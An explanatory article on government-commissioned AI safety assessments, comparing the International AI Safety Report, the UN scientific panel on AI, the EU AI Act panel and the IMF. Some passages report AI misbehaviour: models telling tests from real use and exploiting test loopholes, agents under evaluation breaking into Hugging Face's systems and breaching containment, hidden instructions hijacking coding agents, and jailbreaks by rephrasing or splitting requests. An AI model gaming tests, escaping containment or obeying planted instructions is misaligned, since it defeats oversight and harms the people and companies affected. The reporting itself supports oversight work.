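# Government-commissioned AI safety assessments, and the roles of the UN and the IMF

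## What a government-commissioned AI safety assessment is

A government-commissioned AI safety assessment is a study, formally requested by a government or an international body, of what AI systems can do, what harm they may cause or how well safeguards work. It usually covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots and the software agents that carry out long jobs with little supervision. The most capable of these at any given time are known as frontier models. The practice took its present shape in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the governments there, including those of the United States and China, agreed to support an international report on frontier AI. The UK commissioned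 Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it.

Several bodies now do this work, each under a mandate that sets what its assessments must cover, whom they are for, and what they may not do. The International AI Safety Report, a series that began at Bletchley, reviews research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military domain. National AI safety or security institutes test models. The EU's AI Act Scientific Panel advises the officials who enforce EU law on AI. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which has 191 member states and lends to governments, studies how AI affects growth, jobs and financial stability. Its head has called for safeguards on AI, but press coverage of its October 2026 annual meetings gives no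 indication that it has a mandate to run or coordinate AI safety reviews.

No single body coordinates all of these assessments. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, argued that none could lead the whole effort because the demands on it conflict. Wide participation makes political acceptance easier to win but slows the work. Using only peer-reviewed research protects rigour, but it excludes the newest data, which companies hold.

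### Why governments ask

That last point is one of the two main reasons governments commission assessments. Developers have information about their own models that no ministry can look up, such as test results, usage figures and harms they have observed. They are also concentrated in very few countries. According to UN Panel figures reported in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, and companies in those two countries build almost all the leading general-purpose models.

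The other reason is a shortage of people and equipment. The Panel warned that many countries lack the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems independently. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) relays the finding that developing countries often depend on technology they cannot build, inspect, audit or adapt.

A shortage of technical staff and a shortage of evidence need different remedies, and a government that confuses them will commission the wrong kind of assessment. A review of published research helps a state without technical staff, because one team of specialists reads the literature for every government. It does little about evidence that companies keep private. Pouget and colleagues pointed out that the first UK-led report relied on published sources and had no mechanism for taking in classified or proprietary data. To get that evidence, a government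 needs access to the model or a legal power to demand documents.

Timing makes both problems worse. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The UN Panel framed its task in much the same way when the United Nations (2026) released its Preliminary Report. An annual expert review can't make the evidence arrive sooner, but it eases the dilemma somewhat because a government can act on partial evidence and correct itself at the next edition.

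### Four kinds of assessment

The word "assessment" covers four rather different products, and the quickest way to tell them apart is by the question each one answers.

| Kind | Question | Who asks | Who writes | What comes out | Who may act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis report | What does research show? | A government or the UN General Assembly | Independent experts | A published review that prescribes no policy | Any government; none has to |
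| Model evaluation | What does this system do? | A government or a regulator | Testers at an institute, or outside experts | Test results for a particular system | The developer; a regulator where the law allows |
| Statutory expert advice | Should a regulator act? | Legislators, through a statute | Experts whom the regulator appoints | Opinions and alerts | The regulator |
| Economic surveillance | What happens to growth, jobs and banks? | IMF member states, as a standing task | IMF staff | Reports on economies and financial systems | Finance ministries and central banks |

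A synthesis report reviews existing research without testing any AI systems. The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's annual report are both examples. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the Panel's report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". UN Secretary-General António Guterres explained this restriction to the Panel's members at their first meeting, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. He said that an earlier UN advisory body on AI had done policy work and made recommendations, including the creation of the Panel, but that the Panel's own work was to be scientific.

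A model evaluation is a structured test of what a particular AI system can do or how well its safeguards hold. The first government body dedicated to this testing was the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which was launched at Bletchley (UK government, 2023). By August 2024, ten countries and the EU had committed to setting up such institutes, according to Pouget and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. Testers may therefore miss a dangerous capability, so a test that finds none is weaker evidence than a test that finds one.

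Statutory expert advice comes from a body set up by law to help a regulator decide whether to intervene. The leading example is the EU's panel of 60 members, appointed by the European Commission for renewable 24-month terms. The panel advises on which models carry systemic risk and how to evaluate them. Its distinctive power is to issue a "qualified alert", a reasoned notice to the Commission's AI Office that a model may pose a concrete risk in the EU. Such advice can overlap with testing, since members may also evaluate models for the AI Office, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

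The IMF regularly reviews its members' economies and the world's financial system, which it calls economic surveillance, and it considers AI as a source of both growth and shocks. NDTV's *IMF Flags AI Risks, Cyber Threats To Global Financial Stability* summarises the Global Financial Stability Report of October 2026, in which IMF staff warned that disappointing returns on AI investment could set off a market correction and that severe cyber incidents could disrupt the infrastructure of financial markets. The IMF also studies AI's effect on employment. *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, described the net effect on jobs as positive but expected some young people to end up in poorly paid service work. This is safety work only in a loose sense, because IMF economists can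 estimate what a cyberattack would do to banks, but people who test models have to determine whether a given model could mount the attack.

### Assessing, advising and regulating

Several of these bodies dealt with an incident in 2026 that shows the limits of each one's authority. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

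The UN Panel considered the breach alongside wider research on AI agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the Panel's brief. The Panel concluded that three conditions had come together outside the laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. It did not predict a severe loss of human control, nor did it treat the uncertainty as reassuring. Its role ended with the assessment, as the General Assembly gave it no power to demand documents from OpenAI or order changes to the company's practice.

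The EU's scientific panel had an advisory role. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 and then, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. The companies had to account for every time a model had breached containment, state whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed since.

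The AI Office acted as a regulator, because it sent model providers requests for information and can punish a bad answer. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that these requests are binding, and that a provider that ignores one or answers it misleadingly risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. If the answers fall short, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

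Even in the EU, where advisers work closely with the regulator, their advice does not compel action. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90* of the AI Act, the panel "may" send an alert, and the Commission "may" then use its powers. The IMF has even less of a regulatory role. When Georgieva called for AI safeguards in October 2026, she assigned no specific responsibilities to the countries she named, and the discussion produced no detailed global rulebook, according to the Financial Express' *IMF urges India, US, and China to build guardrails*.

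This matters when a government commissions an assessment. A ministry that wants a dangerous product off the market needs a regulator with good evidence. Another literature review will not give it one, even if distinguished experts write it.

### Who does what in a commissioned review

The same five roles recur across government-commissioned AI safety assessments. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out the rules for the first report in the Bletchley series, gives the fullest written account of them.

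The commissioner asks for the work and sets its mandate. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned the Bletchley series, as the UK government stated at the time, and the General Assembly was the commissioner for the UN Panel.

The authors write the report, and under the UK rules their chair makes the final decisions on its scope, its wording and who joins the writing group.

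The secretariat's staff recruit writers, convene meetings, collate comments, coordinate edits, and advise the chair on making the text suitable for a policy audience. Advising on the text gives them more influence than a purely administrative role would. For the 2026 report, many of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

Government nominees are experts whom states put forward to comment on drafts. They have no veto. If they cannot agree, the chair decides, and a nominee who still objects may have the objection noted in a footnote or appendix.

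Reviewers are outside specialists, civil society groups and companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 report, which covers their products. The writers decided which comments to accept.

The UN divides the same roles differently. Governments exert their influence at the start, when the Secretary-General recommends 40 experts after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them. No separate panel of nominees oversees the experts as they write. The secretariat, under the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, provides support but does not direct the science. The findings do not need UN approval.

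In climate science, by contrast, representatives of 195 governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, in a process that Pouget and colleagues say takes five to seven years. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Both AI reviews lean towards scientific independence. This makes them faster to produce, but it also means that no government has endorsed their findings.

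The pool of authors is also small. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN Panel and sits on the EU's panel, so agreement among the three does not amount to three independent confirmations.

### From Bletchley to November 2026

- 1–2 November 2023: governments met at Bletchley Park. The UK commissioned Bengio's report and launched its AI Safety Institute.
- May 2024: Bengio's team published an interim report. The first full edition followed in January 2025, by the dates in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024).
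- 22 September 2024: UN member states decided, in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact, to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the meeting of governments and others at which the panel presents its report.
- 26 August 2025: the UN General Assembly adopted the terms of both, without a vote.
- February 2026: Bengio's team published the second International AI Safety Report.
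- 3 March 2026: the UN Panel held its first meeting.
- 1 June 2026: the European Commission announced the 60 members of the EU's panel.
- 1 July 2026: the UN Panel released its Preliminary Report, for presentation at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.
- 2 August 2026: the AI Office's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August.
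- 21 September 2026: the UN Panel released its brief on the Hugging Face breach.
- October 2026: the EU's panel held its special meeting on loss of control. In Bangkok the IMF published its financial stability warning, and the chair of the IMF's steering committee issued a statement that the uncertain impact of "advanced intelligence technologies" could amplify financial vulnerabilities, as told in Reuters' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks*.
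- 23 November 2026: the EU's panel met in person for the first time, heard about the AI Office's first enforcement actions and began to scope its own work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

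## Commissioning a review through one government: the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the oldest of these reviews and the easiest for a single government to copy, since it needed no treaty or UN vote. The UK asked for it at a summit, picked a chair, lent him staff and invited other governments to send advisers. This process has so far produced an interim report and two full editions.

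### From request to publication

The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023), a short document from the last day of the Bletchley summit, contains most of the mandate for the review. The review was to cover the latest research on frontier AI and identify where more was needed. It was to make no recommendations on policy or regulation, and it had to be published before the next summit. The UK alone commissioned the review, and Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, described the commission as her own in a later UK government press release.

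The UK also chose Bengio, who can edit the text although the UK cannot. This choice gives a commissioner more influence than any later decision. The UK's statement mentions no open call and no vote by the other governments.

The rules for the report followed in February 2024, together with a list of advisers from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as one inspiration for the rules. The UK adopted the climate panel's demand for objectivity and transparency but left out line-by-line approval by governments. It also let the writers cite high-quality work that has not been peer-reviewed, because the field moves too fast to rely on peer review alone.

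The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists 33 writers: lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, three chapter leads and 28 others, mostly from universities and research organisations in Europe and North America. None lists an AI developer as an employer. The "over 100" experts mentioned in the report's publicity also include government nominees and senior advisers, who comment on drafts but do not write them.

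The chair also appoints the senior advisers, who numbered 24 in 2026 and hold very different views. Geoffrey Hinton has warned that AI could threaten human survival, while Arvind Narayanan of Princeton is a prominent critic of such forecasts. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, from the IMF's research department, advised on the first two publications but is not on the 2026 list. He is the only contributor listed from the IMF, which has no seat on the panel of nominees.

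The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, the Montréal AI institute where Bengio is scientific adviser, share the secretariat. In 2026 nine of its named staff worked at the UK institute and five at Mila, up from one in May 2024, so part of the administration has moved to the chair's own institution.

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies, each sent one nominee. The UK let each government decide what kind of person to send, and their choices differed. On the UK government's membership list of July 2025, Canada's nominee is its chief science adviser, China's is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Japan's is the chief technology officer of Sony. The United States had sent a lawyer from its Department of Commerce.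 A professor can check the science, while an official is better placed to say what a ministry would understand or use. Australia had no nominee that July but later sent Liming Zhu of its national science agency, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The nominees' other task is to promote the findings at home.

The report goes through two rounds of outside review. Subject specialists read early drafts, and the team then sends a consolidated draft to the nominees, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. Reviewers from 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies commented on the 2026 edition. The companies included OpenAI, which was not on the January 2025 list. Zhipu, the only Chinese developer on that earlier list, did not review the 2026 edition, so no Chinese developer did, although the edition discusses several Chinese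 models. Some of the reviewing organisations had ties to the report. SaferAI, for example, employs one of the chapter leads.

The Crown owns the finished text, which carries a UK government research number. Each publication so far has come out shortly before an AI summit. The UK also released the executive summary of the January 2025 edition in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish (UK government, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). The series has since moved to its own website.

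### Who has the last word

Under the UK government's 2024 rules, the nominees should meet at least twice during each report, and they see a near-final version. The chair and the secretariat first look for consensus among them. If a nominee and an author still disagree, the chair decides. A nominee who objects to the decision can make the disagreement public but cannot delay the report.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 states that, under the chair's leadership, "the independent writing team jointly had full discretion over its content". This protects the writers from governments. The 2024 rules place the chair above the rest of the team, so "jointly" does not imply a vote among the writers. The UK wrote those rules for the first report only and planned to review them before another, but in July 2025 the UK government still referred readers to the same document when describing the panel's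 work on the second report.

The contents list of the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), includes a one-page section for dissent, headed "Differing views". The contents lists of the two full editions have no such section, although a footnote could still record an objection. The reason is not clear from these lists. Perhaps the nominees agreed more, or perhaps they preferred to settle their differences while the draft was still open.

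The UK government also claims that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the 2025 edition. Taken literally, that is too strong, because governments and companies commented on the draft and government staff advised the chair. The rules support the narrower claim that no government or company could insist on a change, and a commissioner who copies this model should promise only that.

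### What the mandate leaves out

The Bletchley governments asked about frontier AI, and Bengio's team wrote a report on general-purpose AI alone. The case for this scope is that general-purpose AI has advanced fastest and researchers have studied its risks least. A small team can also cover a narrow subject between two summits. But many systems that governments buy or regulate do a single job, such as matching faces or scoring loan applications, and the report offers little to officials responsible for them.

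In 2026 the team narrowed the subject again, to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered, and the separate sections on market concentration and the global divide in AI research. Bengio defends the cuts by arguing that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that the UN Panel can take on AI's wider social effects. But the Panel's first comprehensive report is not due until 2027, which leaves a gap for any ministry that used the 2025 edition for those subjects. Bengio himself cares about some of the omitted subjects. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he worried that people pay too little attention to how AI could create monopolies or help politicians tighten their hold on power.

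The report gives risks far more space than benefits. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the benefits in healthcare, research and education, and argue that governments will realise them fully only if they manage the risks. This focus is sensible, since AI's benefits already have many advocates. But a government deciding whether to restrict a model also needs to weigh the benefits, and has to commission a fuller assessment of them elsewhere, for example from economists. This gap matters most in poorer countries. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, ties AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data.

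The decision not to make recommendations has shaped the series more than any other. China, the EU and the United States regulate AI in very different ways, and a report that endorsed one approach would have been hard for the others to support. Governments also have less reason to fight over the wording of a report that recommends no policies. Clare, one of the two lead writers, told China Daily that policymakers should first try to understand the situation, wherever they stand on particular policies. Making no recommendations also lets scientists report that a safeguard fails without having to defend a law.

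There are two good objections. First, countries without technical staff most need a shared review, but they are also the least able to turn 220 pages of findings into a rule or a budget. Second, Bengio told Transformer that AI is advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, which he thinks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers", but nothing in the mandate helps policymakers who don't know how to respond.

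The other objection is that evidence and advice are harder to separate than the mandate suggests. A chapter of the 2026 edition assesses methods of managing risk and finds that several layers of safeguards are more reliable than one. A regulator will almost certainly take that as a hint. The rule against giving advice is still worth keeping in a report that many governments sponsor. Each government can pay separately for a short paper on what the findings mean for its own laws, and a small state should plan for that paper from the start.

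Relying on one host government made the work fast. The interim report came out six months after Bletchley, and Pouget and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), credited the UK-led effort with accomplishing a lot quickly. The arrangement has also proved sturdier than one might expect, since the series outlived the Conservative government that started it. The drawback is that other countries depend on the UK. They send nominees but do not control the secretariat, and a change in British priorities or budgets could end the project. The UK government says it agreed with the participating countries to run the secretariat only until they settle on a long-term international home. In February 2026 the secretariat was still in the AI Security Institute and Mila.

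### The three publications compared

| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, by the report's own count | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Named writers, without the chair | 16 | 29 | 33 |
| Who nominated the advisory panel | 30 countries, EU, UN | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN | 29 countries, EU, OECD, UN |
| Nominee from the United States | Yes | Yes | No |
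| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI and technical ways to reduce them | The same, with more on open-weight models | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI only |
| Outside organisations that commented | 5, all based in the UK | 19 civil society groups, 14 companies | 30 civil society groups, 18 companies |
| Summit it preceded | Seoul | Paris | India AI Impact Summit |

Bengio called the interim report the beginning of a journey and expected that it had missed some evidence. The report described research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science". Some of its experts thought progress was by far most likely to slow, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely.

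For the January 2025 edition, which the UK government published, the team nearly doubled the number of writers and opened the draft to companies. It added a section on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It also began listing evidence gaps and the main difficulties facing policymakers. The team finished writing on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI announced much better test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note at the front reminding readers that AI had improved since the team finished. The team has since begun publishing short updates between editions.

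The 2026 edition had new lead writers, and only 13 of its 33 writers had worked on the previous one. The OECD contributed four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, helped with forecasts of AI capabilities. These additions give a planning ministry specific cases to prepare for, whereas earlier editions had mostly described the experts' disagreement about the future.

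The United States' departure from the panel is the most visible political change. An official from its Department of Commerce sat on the panel for the first two publications, and another was still listed in July 2025. The February 2026 edition lists no American nominee. Bengio has said that the United States commented on earlier drafts and then declined to put its name to the final version. Every other country on the January 2025 panel, including China, stayed.

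The American departure did little harm to the science, because American academics still wrote large parts of the 2026 edition and American companies still reviewed it. It also did not remove an endorsement, since a government that sends a nominee does not endorse the findings, and every edition carries a disclaimer to that effect. The loss is diplomatic, because most of the leading developers are American. When other governments ask those companies or their regulators to act on the report, they can no longer say that Washington helped to oversee it. The departure is easy to miss because the 2026 text repeatedly refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", a total made up of 29 countries and three organisations.

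### What the 2026 edition found

The report assesses what general-purpose AI can do, what emerging risks it poses, and how well people can manage them. It covers evidence published before December 2025. The executive summary mostly indicates confidence with words such as "plausible" and "uncertain" rather than with probabilities.

**What AI can do.** Bengio and colleagues found that capabilities had kept improving, above all in mathematics, coding and work without supervision. Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the launch, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report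 (2026) referred to tasks lasting "multiple hours" and omitted the word "reliably". An official who quotes the release will therefore give a more impressive figure than one who quotes the report.

The report also calls AI performance "jagged" because systems that answered expert-level science questions still miscounted the objects in a picture or failed to recover from simple mistakes in a long task. At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, although adoption probably remained below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The report's greatest uncertainty is about the future. It says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, and does not favour any of these outcomes.

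The evidence on AI's risks is strongest for harms that are already happening. Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people who never consented, but nobody has good data on how common this is. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers also use AI in cyber operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. The report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such tools.

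AI systems can supply expert-level laboratory instructions, but it is unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still hinders someone trying to make a biological weapon. Early studies of employment showed no overall effect but some decline in demand for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing, and economists disagree about what will happen next. There are also early signs that relying on AI weakens critical thinking.

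In the report's most reassuring finding, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They also found that systems were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. This judgment predates the Hugging Face breach of summer 2026, so any quotation of it should include its date. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks that depend on future capabilities.

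The report found that safeguards had improved but were still not dependable. Harmful answers were harder to get than before, but users could still sometimes get them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Tests before release did not reliably predict how a system would behave in use, which the report calls the "evaluation gap". Open-weight models are even harder to manage, because developers cannot recall them after release and users can remove their safeguards more easily.

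In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. Most such measures remained voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some into law. The report also reviews ways for societies to absorb the damage when some safeguards fail, such as stronger critical infrastructure and tools that detect AI-generated content.

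## Commissioning a review through the UN: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

The UN took 21 months to get from a decision in principle to a first report, compared with six for the UK-led review. It took longer because member states first had to negotiate a mandate, look for authors in every region and appoint them. This process produced a standing panel that reports every year and belongs to no single government. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, eight of them in Africa.

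### How the mandate took shape

The proposal came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts who advised UN Secretary-General António Guterres. They spent nearly a year mapping the gaps in international discussion of AI and concluded that governments lacked a scientific basis for that discussion, according to Minkara (2026) of the UN's information centre in Washington. Member states took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 but left the terms to later talks.

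According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), Spain and Costa Rica led those talks, which began in New York in January 2025. The clause on military subjects changed during the talks. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the words "non-military domain" described only the commitments in the Compact. The United Nations draft of 24 June applied them to the resolution itself, and by 17 July the draft also applied them to "the activities of the Panel". The General Assembly adopted that wording. Although the clause is in the preamble, the Panel treats it as binding.

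The Assembly adopted the text, resolution 79/325, on 26 August 2025 without a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records the main blocs' reactions. The Group of 77 and China, which negotiates for developing countries, said it had shown "considerable flexibility" and still wanted robust help building AI capacity. The European Union said its priority had been the Panel's scientific independence.

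### What the resolution requires

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) requires the Panel to give governments one summary report a year and allows it to add thematic briefs when it considers them necessary. The Panel may also set up working groups and consult outside experts informally.

Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are ineligible. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and must keep these disclosures up to date if the Assembly appoints them. They must also commit to doing substantial work on the drafts. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

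Besides presenting the annual report at the Global Dialogue, the co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views.

The resolution has gaps that a commissioner would do well to fill. Governments did not specify how the Panel should settle disagreements, what evidence it should accept or whether outsiders should review its drafts, and they did not give it its own budget. In February 2026, the UK's representative urged the Panel's new members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

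### Choosing the 40 members

The Secretary-General's open call drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026) reports that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies now coordinates the Panel's secretariat, so it both helped choose the members and supports their work.

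An open call gives a government less control than the UK had when it picked Yoshua Bengio. Governments still have a role in the choice, because the Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to the candidates they nominate under the resolution. He also had to balance regions, sexes and levels of technological development, a balance that a list of the most cited AI researchers would not have had.

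Guterres announced his 40 candidates on 4 February 2026, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The Assembly voted on them as a single list eight days later, so a state that disliked one candidate had no convenient way to object. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it suspected that Russia's nominee had a conflict of interest.

### The American objection

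The United States forced a vote on the list. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), 117 member states voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

The American representative registered a "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted" and invoked national sovereignty. She called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition in this century. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel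 on the impact of artificial intelligence* identifies her as Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, and quotes her as saying that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate."

Supporters of the Panel gave two main answers. Spain's representative, who also spoke for Costa Rica, argued that AI makes countries depend on one another and requires frameworks "that no State can build by itself". Guterres argued that independent science would let every member state take part on an equal footing, whatever its technological capacity. The Group of 77 and China (2026) made a similar argument about developing countries and regretted that anyone had called a vote.

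The American charge is wrong as a description of the Panel. The Panel's forty scientists review published research and may not prescribe policy, so they cannot dictate anything to Washington. The charge is a stronger objection to what some of the Panel's supporters hope will follow. In the same statement, the Group of 77 and China called for "comprehensive international frameworks" and said the Panel's task included advising on fair access to AI, although the resolution does not include this. In June the group asked whether the first report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". Bengio, by then co-chair, replied that it would not, because recommendations would quickly politicise the Panel.

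Two of the Panel's members are from the United States, despite the objection. But the US government had now distanced itself from both international reviews, since it also had no nominee on the second International AI Safety Report.

### Four months of work

The Panel first met in March 2026 and had to deliver before the Global Dialogue in early July. Its members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate from the Philippines, as co-chairs. The two described their method to the General Assembly on 19 June, and the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) is a transcript of that meeting.

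The Panel split into seven working groups by subject. Members ranked the groups and joined those where their expertise would help most. Each group had a volunteer facilitator who kept it on schedule and had no extra say over the findings. Any member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. The whole Panel also met online every week, so most members had two or three meetings a week on top of their ordinary jobs.

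In April the Panel met for three days in Madrid to settle the structure of the report. It also formed a smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. Bengio called the meeting an "unequivocal success" and asked governments to pay for more of them. A commissioner with a short deadline should probably budget for such a meeting at the start, since the Panel held its own with less than three months left.

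The Panel also set its rule for disagreements in Madrid. When the writing period ended, each member could read the whole report and either sign off or dissent, and the Panel would state any dissent at the end. No member could veto the majority view. Nobody dissented. Giving the chair the final say, as the Bletchley series does, is quicker, but a government that distrusts the chair then has less reason to trust the result.

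Ressa told the Assembly that when 40 people must agree, they build towards the centre, and that readers should treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That is fair for findings on which members differed only about how serious a risk is. But her remark doesn't show that the Panel privately believes something much worse, because negotiation also removes contested claims about benefits, and Ressa said that members from developing countries had pressed for attention to AI's opportunities.

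The secretariat gave substantial help. Three staff from the United Nations University supported the editing and drafting, and they answered to the Panel on substance so that UN managers could not steer the text. Nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN. Governments seem to have had no chance to comment on a draft. Twelve days before publication, the EU's representative was still asking the co-chairs to share their main conclusions.

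The process had no equivalent of the two rounds of outside review in the Bletchley series. Bengio said only that the Panel might later set up a way to consult outside experts. The lack of such review is a serious weakness in a report on so many subjects, since even 40 members will include only a few specialists on each.

### The seven domains

The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers one domain for each working group. It deals mainly with general-purpose AI but has much more on benefits, culture and human rights than the Bletchley series does.

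| Domain | Main finding | Example from the report |
|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | Systems increasingly reason and act, and methods of evaluation lag behind | The best score on a test of PhD-level science rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95% |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Tools built for one task bring measurable gains where local institutions can use them | AI helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease |
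| Economy | Gains depend on investment in skills, data and new ways of working | US workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs saw a relative fall in employment of about 15% |
| Security, systems and environment | AI can attack, and attackers can hijack it | Hidden instructions tricked coding agents in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | The design of persuasive systems matters more than any single false item | False claims persuaded people as well as true ones did |
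| Culture, autonomy and child safety | AI serves English speakers best, and companion chatbots have spread ahead of safety evidence | Machine translation for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" |
| Management, governance and reliability | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure real-world effects | Some have no means of measurement, and others count only inputs |

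The Panel's treatment of benefits is more useful to governments than the usual list of promising applications, because the Panel examines what made them work. The Indian screening programme prevented blindness because a care network already existed to treat the patients it identified. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved performance in mathematics practice by 48 per cent, and a tutoring system that gave guided hints improved it by 127 per cent. The students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse in a later test.

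### The main safety findings

The Panel warns above all that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or control them. It says this is partly because companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. Drug and aircraft makers face independent assessment, but the Panel wrote that assurance of safety in AI "largely depends on developer goodwill".

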